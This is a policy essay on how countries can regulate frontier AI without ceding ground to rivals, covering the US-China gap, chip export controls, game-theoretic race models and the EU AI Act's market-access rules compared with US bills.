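# Designing AI rules that do not handicap the country that adopts them: market access, reciprocity, conditional pauses and export controls

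## The objection that one country's AI rules handicap it

Governments considering rules for artificial intelligence (AI) want to protect people from unsafe systems. But they also regard AI as a source of economic and military strength, so they are reluctant to slow the companies that build it. The unilateral-handicap objection is the claim that a country that regulates its own AI developers loses ground to rivals that do not. In American debates, the rival is nearly always China.

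Legislators can take this objection seriously and still regulate AI. Some rules burden foreign companies as much as domestic ones, and others take effect only once rivals accept similar rules. There are precedents in product-safety law, climate policy and the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### The objection in its proponents' words

Some of the bluntest recent versions of this objection came in response to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Congress on March 25, 2026. The bill would halt construction of new data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, until Congress passes safeguards. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned that a moratorium amounts to waving a "surrender flag" to China, as Daly reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Senator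 John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed, writing, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." In another post, which Fox News quoted, he called the moratorium "China First".

Fetterman objected to a halt to building, not to every AI rule. In the "China First" post he also wrote that the country could have "appropriate guardrails" without giving China the win. The bill's sponsors did not really dispute the objection. Asked about China at their press conference, Sanders said that in a sane world American and Chinese leaders would sit down together. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, his partner on the bill, said that development could continue once the companies supplied their own energy and paid for their own infrastructure. Sanders's answer depends on an agreement that the two governments have not made, and hers depends on the moratorium ending before it sets the country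 back much.

Newspaper commentators describe two ways the loss would come about. *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future*, an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, argues that halting construction "would simply shift investment, talent, and innovation elsewhere" while China kept building. Economists call this leakage: a regulated activity moves, with its risks, to a place without the rule. If leakage were complete, the country would lose an industry and nobody would be safer. The op-ed also cites the shrinking order books of American builders, so its case for data centers does not rest on China alone. A commentary in the Miami Herald argues instead that AI would keep growing in the United States, but more slowly and at a higher price, and that the country would damage a cycle in which better chips make better applications possible and demand for those applications pays for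 more infrastructure.

European governments have the same worry about weapons. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves in comparison with adversaries. In the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. Unlike Burgum's image of a surrender flag, this comparison allows for a better outcome in which both sides hold back, though neither can count on the other to do so.

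Brekelmans said that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use. But only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed its 20 non-binding principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them, as Dawn reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Their refusal is not clear evidence of the dilemma, because several delegates blamed strained relations between Washington and its European allies, and the United States had endorsed a more modest text at earlier summits.

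### Frontier models and the chips behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about law and help plan an experiment. Developers train such a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in October 2026, has 3 trillion parameters.

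Most of the leading AI models come from the United States and China. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives a count of 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese competitors include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Xiaomi. The American developers mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service. Chinese developers more often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

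Every developer of frontier models needs advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) working together for weeks or months, and serving it to customers takes more. Nvidia, an American company, designs roughly 90% of the GPUs that the world uses for AI (Hajdari, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, 2026). Chips are easier to control than ideas or files because they are physical and expensive, and few companies can supply them. A government that controls their sale can therefore limit what foreign developers train.

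The United States uses that hold through export controls, which are government bans or license requirements on sending goods, software or services to foreign users. Chinese companies got around the American controls by renting computing power from data centers abroad that had Nvidia chips, but a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 now requires licenses for large-scale access of that kind. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told reporters that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or longer if the company lost its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November but may have to wait until early 2027 or later.

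These are forecasts from unnamed sources, and chips explain only part of the trouble at Z.AI. The other part is that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. The chip shortage also pushes developers to build more efficient models. In late November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

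### How far Chinese developers trail

Reports of the gap use two different units, which causes much of the confusion about it. One is the difference in test scores. Hajdari reports that in March 2026 the best American model in Stanford's index led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, and in October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3%. The other unit is time, measured as how many months ago American developers reached the level of today's best Chinese model. A difference in score small enough to look like parity can amount to many months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

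Time is the more useful unit for a legislator, since rules cost developers time. From 2023 to early 2026 every model at the very front of Epoch AI's index was American, and Chinese models followed seven months behind on average, never closer than four months and at one point as far back as 14. The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, as CAISI (2026) reported. Its British counterpart looked only at cyber capabilities. There V4 Pro and a Z.AI model performed about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older, against a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

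Then, in July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios (2026) ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead." The model had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI products in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a web page that users see. On a broader ranking of text answers, though, Axios compared it with Anthropic's previous flagship. A joint evaluation by the British and American testing offices, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. A developer can catch up in one skill while remaining well behind in another, and cyber skills matter more to a security official than web design does.

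Recent estimates of the American lead differ. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index in October, Franzen reports. In December EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) calculated that the model had matched a closed American one within 93 days, but was still 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on the index that Franzen cites. The chip rules and the blocking of distillation could push Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Three to nine months is a fair working range for the lead in late 2026, though the low end rests on one model and the high end on a projection. A rule that delayed American developers by a few weeks would not erase such a lead, but a moratorium with no fixed end might.

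These estimates all assume that American developers are working at full speed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that anyone considering a slowdown needs to know how large the gap would be if the United States slowed. It separates China's homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic computing power, talent and data, from those derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If the frontier stopped moving, Chinese developers could reach it by learning from American models, but they would have to get past it by their own means. The delay at Z.AI suggests that the derived share is not trivial. As far as I know, the published estimates don't settle how large it is.

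### Where a rule can attach

How much a rule handicaps the country that adopts it depends largely on what the rule applies to. A developer-based rule applies to companies because they develop AI in the country that makes the rule. An example would be a requirement that every laboratory in the United States pass a safety test before training a larger model. The objection is strong against this kind of rule, because a laboratory in China that competes for the same customers would not have to pass the test. The data center moratorium applies to buildings instead of developers, but only to buildings in the United States, so it has much the same weakness.

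Lawmakers can instead attach the duty to the product on sale. A market-access rule binds anyone who sells or supplies AI in a market, wherever the model was built, so foreign companies have no advantage there over domestic ones. Such a rule is often also extraterritorial, meaning it has legal effect on conduct or companies outside the country that makes it. A large market's rule may spread abroad, because companies may find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere and foreign legislatures may copy the law. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the European Union (EU). The effect is de facto when companies spread the rules by choice and de jure when foreign laws do. A border adjustment is a charge or requirement on imports that matches what domestic producers already bear. The EU applies one to the carbon emissions from making certain imported goods.

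A country can also attach its rules to the inputs that AI developers need, most obviously chips. If it controls the supply of chips, it can refuse to sell them to countries that do not hold their own developers to adequate safety standards. For this it needs a comparability test, a procedure for deciding whether another country's rules are equivalent to its own. Or it can combine limits on its own developers with export controls on a rival, so that both slow down and it keeps its lead.

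A rule can also depend on what another country does. Members of an agreement can restrict trade with countries that have not joined, which makes staying outside expensive. The Montreal Protocol did this for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A conditional pause is a halt or slowdown that takes effect, or continues, only if named others also restrain themselves. One form of restraint is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. Hajdari reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government in July 2026 to help with pacing. Any such bargain requires a way to check that the other side is keeping it.

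Market and trade rules apply when someone sells or ships a product, so they do not cover a developer's use of a model inside its own company, known as internal deployment. They are also hard to apply to open-weight models, because customs officers cannot stop parameters that are already on the internet.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act covers suppliers to the European market, including foreign ones, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so export controls are the main federal constraint. California requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has enacted a similar law. New York's governor has also ordered a temporary moratorium on new data centers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control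 of AI Data Centers*. In China, models must clear government safety and content reviews before release, though the reviews do not cover later changes, Hajdari writes. Beijing thus regulates its developers but has shown no sign of wanting to slow them down.

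## Working out which race argument a rule must answer

In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China." Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote that sentence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to illustrate the usual objection. It combines two claims, that a moratorium would do harm at home and that it would help a rival. A law that addressed the first might do nothing about the second.

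The unilateral-handicap objection is really a bundle of four claims:

- Compliance costs hurt domestic firms.
- Development moves abroad.
- A rival takes the technical or military lead.
- Restraint is futile because the danger arises elsewhere.

Any of these arguments can be true while the others are false, so a legislator needs to know which one an opponent is making and what fact would settle it.

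### An example with two countries

Suppose customers spend $100bn a year on AI, with $50bn spent in country A, $20bn in country B and $30bn everywhere else. A and B have one developer each, and A's is six months ahead. A's legislature passes a safety rule that costs a developer $1bn a year and delays each of its releases by three months. The figures are invented, though a six-month lead is within the range of recent estimates for the United States over China.

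Suppose also that the rule is developer-based. A's firm pays $1bn a year wherever its customers live. B's firm pays nothing, even on what it sells in A, and can compete for the whole $100bn without waiting for any tests. A's firm releases each model three months later than it otherwise would, so its lead shrinks from six months to three. Customers in A can choose between tested models from their own country's firm and untested ones from B's.

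### What would make each claim true

The $1bn compliance cost is the easiest part to check, because an official can estimate it from the firm's accounts, leaving out any tests the firm would have run anyway. It equals one percent of the world market, so the rule costs A's firm at least as much profit as losing one percentage point of world sales. Compliance costs put domestic firms at a disadvantage if the rule adds work that foreign competitors do not have to do, and if the bill is large relative to the sales they compete for. The delay could easily cost more. If late releases moved three percentage points of the market to B's firm, A's firm would lose $3bn of sales a year. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raising the concern about delay at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

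A's firm could save the $1bn and the three months by moving its laboratory to a country without a similar rule, and it could still sell in A because the rule does not cover imports. It would move if those savings exceeded the cost of moving. A firm can't easily move a data center, but it can build the next one somewhere else. An official can watch where the firm orders chips, signs power contracts and hires researchers, and compare that with its plans before the rule. Without the comparison, opponents could blame the rule for a move that the firm made for cheap electricity.

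Whether a rival takes the lead depends on whether the delays accumulate. If A's firm can train its next model while officials test the last one, every release comes three months late, and A's lead shrinks to three months and stays there. But if the firm must finish testing one model before it starts training the next, each release adds another three months of delay. A loses its six-month lead after two releases and is three months behind after the third. To check the claim, an official needs the developer's training schedule as well as an estimate of the lead.

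If B's firm learns mostly from the models that A's firm releases, as Chinese developers partly do from American ones, a delay in A also delays B, and the lead could stay close to six months.

A technical lead also has to be turned into a military one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the skeptics' point that even brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. It also cites others who think espionage would make any advantage brief. And a rule that delays public release can still let A's own armed forces use the model.

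Restraint is futile if somebody else would soon build an equally dangerous system and the harm would cross borders. This argument is far more plausible for some harms than for others. If a model from B helps someone make a pathogen, A's tests on its own developer will not keep the disease out. But if A's firm sells software that gives patients bad medical advice, a rule that makes the firm fix it protects those patients whatever B does. Officials can identify the harms that would cross borders and then count the developers who could reach the same capability within a year or so.

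Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. A project with that aim may be nowhere near achieving it, so 72 is a poor guide to how many rivals a country has. In the example, only B's firm is close. It could build a dangerous system six months after A's firm would have, so A's restraint alone would delay such a system by at most six months unless B depends on A's models.

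### Two games with one number changed

The claims about the lead and about futility depend on what B does, so game theory can help with them. Each country can either restrain its developer or race. Each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. A country that restrains alone gets 0, and in a prisoner's dilemma its racing rival gets 4. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
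|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an assurance game, racing against a restrained rival is worth only 2. A country might value this outcome so low because the race could end in a disaster that harms the winner too. Writers on AI also call this game a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
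| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains with probability p, restraint gives A an average of 3p in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives A 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, so racing is better by 1 whatever A believes about B. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

In the assurance game, restraint is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is at least as good when p ≥ ½. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will restrain, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. At 40%, the figures are 1.2 and 1.4, so A should race. The threshold rises with the value of racing against a restrained rival. If that value were 2.5 instead of 2, A would need to be at least two-thirds sure that B would restrain.

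The two games therefore need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing even if it believes B's promise not to race, so somebody has to change the payoffs. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 1 on any country that races would be enough. In the assurance game, A only needs confidence that B will not race, which it might get from a conditional pledge or from inspections.

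### What the formal race models find

In both tables, restraint is all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each side chooses how careful to be. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

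Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. The answer depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

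Safety stops at 1 in each case. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra competitors make these races more dangerous and, more surprisingly, so does knowing where teams stand. A team that doesn't know its own position cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it win, but a leader that sees a rival just behind can. When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, it can be safer for teams to know about each other than to know only about themselves.

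The formula s = Δ/e also means that the safety level a leader can maintain is proportional to its lead. At e = 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.3 allows a level of 0.3. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued along these lines in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the government would want to use its lead that way. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intend.

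Real research also involves luck, so the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, include this luck in a model of two states. State A's chance of winning is exp(m·k_A) / [exp(m·k_A) + exp(m·k_B)], where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. If two equally capable states choose the same safety level and one then cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when m is 1, and to about 73% when m is 10. As m approaches infinity, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

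Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is. For one set of values that they plot, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and more dangerous above it. As in the earlier model, total ignorance is never worse than private knowledge, but no government can choose it.

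They also consider a case in which the loser's experiments can cause disasters. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because caution slows it down just as much but reduces only part of the risk. This is a milder form of the futility claim, because A's restraint still reduces the danger, though by less than if only A's firm could cause a disaster.

Their historical cases loosely fit the pattern. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles fast, then learned in 1961 that they had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 was a true, public demonstration that the race was close. President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, gave the American satellite program new priority, and it succeeded four months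 after Sputnik. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because the danger in the missile race was an arms buildup, whereas the model is about accidents during development.

Publishing how capable A and B are is therefore reassuring while A is far ahead and nobody knows which research will work, but it could be harmful once A's lead is down to three months and the remaining steps are clear.

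### Which game the United States and China are in

Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage and disputes it. The disagreement is largely about how much the winner gains and how much everyone might lose.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a condition for distinguishing a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. Suppose the country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of F and the other gets S. A careful country facing a rival that accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c from the added risk. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(F − S) > c. With F = 10, S = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. If c is 1,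 the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 3, it is an assurance game.

In the LessWrong post's test, a country that builds superintelligence alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it loses control, which happens with probability q. If nobody builds, both countries get 0, so pausing is the better reply to a pause when q > W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post cites Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who have both put the probability at 10% or more.

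These tests give different answers partly because they describe different kinds of restraint. In the RAND model, one of the two countries develops AGI even if both are careful, so each must still worry about coming second. In the post, a mutual pause means nobody builds it, so the harm of losing to a rival drops out of the condition. A rule like A's, with its three-month delay, is closer to the RAND case, and for ordinary commercial models c may well be small enough to make it a prisoner's dilemma. A moratorium on superintelligence is closer to the post's case, and an assurance game seems to describe it better if leaders take a 10% risk of catastrophe seriously.

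Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same conclusion about superintelligence by starting from an assumption made by people who want to race, that it would overpower any army, including one with nuclear weapons. If so, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it, and a rival might start a war to stop the project. Both countries should then prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman do not extend this argument to AI in general, where they think arms control is unlikely to work because military and civilian systems look so alike.

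All of this assumes that both countries are trying to finish first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange in an all-out race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger view, that the real race is among mostly American companies. But the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53bn of investment. Abraham and colleagues suggest that China may care more about using AI widely than about inventing it first. If so, China would gain less from finishing first, and a prisoner's dilemma would be less likely. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China could start racing because Americans insist that it already is.

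The two countries may not even face the same choice. Roussel and colleagues modeled a leader and a laggard separately, assuming that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the race is winner-takes-all, the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides behaved alike, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If there is also little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that the leader should pause even if the laggard races, and that the laggard should race even if the leader pauses. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) are less pessimistic about laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If A and B are in the first situation, though, B will race however much it trusts A. To change that, A would have to make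 racing less rewarding for B.

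## Regulating entry to the market instead of the developer

Suppose customers in country A spend $50bn a year on AI, half the world total, and a firm in country B wants some of that money. A's legislature can require B's firm to pass A's safety tests before it sells in A, just as A's own firm must. Governments already apply market-access rules like this to imported cars and medicines. The EU's AI Act extends the approach to AI, and a legislator can borrow much of its wording.

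### How the AI Act reaches foreign companies

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. Free supply counts if it is part of a commercial activity. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the Act also covers importers and distributors.

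A rule that covered only sales in the EU would miss some systems that affect people there. For example, an employer in Paris might send job applications to a contractor in B, whose software ranks the candidates. The ranking determines who gets an interview in the EU, even though nobody has sold any software there. Article 2 also covers foreign providers and deployers (users of AI in their own work) when the system's output is used in the EU. The Act's preamble narrows this to output that the company intends for use there. This part of the article applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as the ranking software, and not to a general-purpose model on its own.

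A's legislature could do most of this in two sentences. The first would forbid anyone, wherever they are based, to supply a frontier model to users in A, paid or free, until the model had passed A's tests. The second would apply the same condition to services that a company performs abroad for customers in A using such a model. The legislature would still have to decide what to exempt. The EU exempts military uses and some research, and much internal deployment also falls outside its rules.

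### What the provider of a model must do

The provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorized representative inside it before placing the model on the market, so that officials have someone within reach of their own courts. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

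Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must test the models, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The usual estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, while one with 200 billion parameters trained on the same data comes to 1.8 × 10^25.

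A threshold like this can miss an efficient foreign developer. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to justify doing so. Free, open-weight models below the threshold are also exempt from the documentation duties and from the need for a representative if their licenses are permissive enough. Since Chinese developers favor open weights, a rule that is neutral on its face can burden them less.

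The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For the uses of AI that the Act bans, the limit is 7% or €35m. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and for some companies that power will matter more than the fine.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Guides to the Act give different dates because the EU changed them in July 2026, days before many of the Act's duties were due to begin. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dates from July 8, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on July 27. Guides written before then give August 2026 as the start date for the rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit.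 Those rules now start in 2027 or 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The postponements do not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses; staff training in AI | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
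| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | August 2, 2026 |
| Enforcement powers of national market authorities | August 2, 2026 |
| Bans on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Providers' duty to mark AI-generated content (postponed) | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models sold before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
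| Stand-alone high-risk systems (postponed) | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into other products (postponed) | August 2, 2028 |

The date for marking content comes from VdA, a Portuguese law firm. A date in the table does not guarantee enforcement. National authorities have had their powers since August, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can begin only once a member state has set up its authority. For general-purpose models, the Commission enforces the law itself, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus widened the AI Office's role. So a foreign developer that sells a frontier model in Europe today must meet all the duties if the model is new, and the Commission can already fine it for neglecting them.

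### Whether American laws and bills cover foreign developers

*Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares the laws on frontier models that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None of the three would override stronger state laws, but a Senate draft in September would have, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

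| Measure | Status | Developers covered | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Those using more than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500m in yearly revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Much the same, if the model has a link to New York | Much the same |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Since revised | Those using more than 10^26 operations, in tiers by revenue and spending | Published safety plans, yearly audits |
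| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3, 2026 | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Government tests before internal or external use |

California defines a frontier developer by how much computing power a company used, regardless of where it used it. A Chinese company that offers a large enough model to Californians therefore fits the definition, though a court would probably require evidence that it does business in the state. New York's law is more explicit and applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Both states apply the revenue test only to "large" developers, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes, so a foreign start-up with small sales must still meet the basic duties. Penalties are far lower than in Europe. California's maximum is $1m per violation, whereas a European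 fine of 3% of turnover would be $900m for a company with sales of $30bn.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to the European approach. It defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. In American law, foreign commerce is trade between the United States and other countries, so the definition would cover a Chinese laboratory that sells access to Americans but probably not one that serves only Chinese customers.

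The bill's size tiers weaken that coverage. A "large" developer must have had more than $50m in revenue and spent at least $1bn on AI development over the previous three years. Only large developers must publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor. The thresholds rise to $5bn and $10bn for a "very large" developer, which must also submit to assessment by a licensed verification organization. If a Chinese company built an equally capable model for $900m, it would be exempt from nearly everything its American competitors had to do. The regulator could raise these thresholds, and the one for computing power, but not lower them, even though cheaper training is the more likely problem. A drafter worried about handicapping domestic firms should set the tiers by what a model can do or how many people use it, rather than by what it cost to build.

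Hashim and colleagues write that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so even complete coverage would impose fairly little on anyone. The other two proposals would require more. If the MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to any release in the United States, it would work as a market-access rule, and foreign developers would need a license too. The SAFE AI Act is harder to apply abroad because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier labs" without defining which ones. American officials can't work inside a Beijing laboratory without China's consent, so for foreign companies the bill would need a substitute, such as refusing entry to any model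 whose developer had not accepted equivalent inspection. Without one, the SAFE AI Act's strictest parts would be developer-based rules, vulnerable to the race arguments against such rules.

Another American draft, a bill from the Office of Senator Blackburn, adopts the idea of a local representative. It includes a "foreign agent registration requirement" for foreign AI developers, with a public registry. A similar provision could be added to any of the three proposals.

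### The break-even point for a foreign firm

In the running example, A now replaces its developer-based rule with a market-access rule. Each firm must spend $1bn a year on A's tests if it wants to sell there, and each waits three months before releasing a model in A. Suppose each firm keeps 20 cents of every dollar of sales as profit before paying for the tests. B's firm should stay if

0.20 × (its yearly sales in A) > $1bn,

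which means sales of more than $5bn. That is 10% of A's $50bn market. If B's firm expects to sell $8bn there, it earns $1.6bn, pays $1bn for the tests and is still $600m better off than if it left.

A country whose customers spend $3bn a year cannot insist on the same tests. Even a firm that won every customer would make only $600m in profit there, so it would leave. Country B, with a $20bn market, could make a similar demand of A's firm only if the firm expected to win at least a quarter of that market. Small countries can get around this by pooling their markets and accepting one set of tests, as the EU's 27 members do. The result also depends heavily on the profit margin, with break-even revenue falling to $2.5bn at a 40% margin and rising to $10bn at 10%.

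The example also shows why A needs the power to exclude a model. Suppose B's firm has worldwide sales of $20bn, and A copies the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide sales. The firm could skip the tests, pay $600m and keep $1bn of its $1.6bn profit in A, compared with $600m if it complied. The fine exceeds the cost of the tests only for firms with more than $33bn in worldwide sales. If A can take the model off the market, B's firm loses the whole $1.6bn by refusing, which is more than the $1bn cost of the tests.

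Most of the handicap from the earlier version of the rule disappears within A's market. Both firms pay the same amount and wait the same three months, so A's firm keeps its six-month lead with customers there. It also gains nothing by moving its laboratory abroad, because the duty applies to sales in A. If B's firm leaves A's market rather than comply, A's firm gains some of its customers, but people in A have less choice and may pay more.

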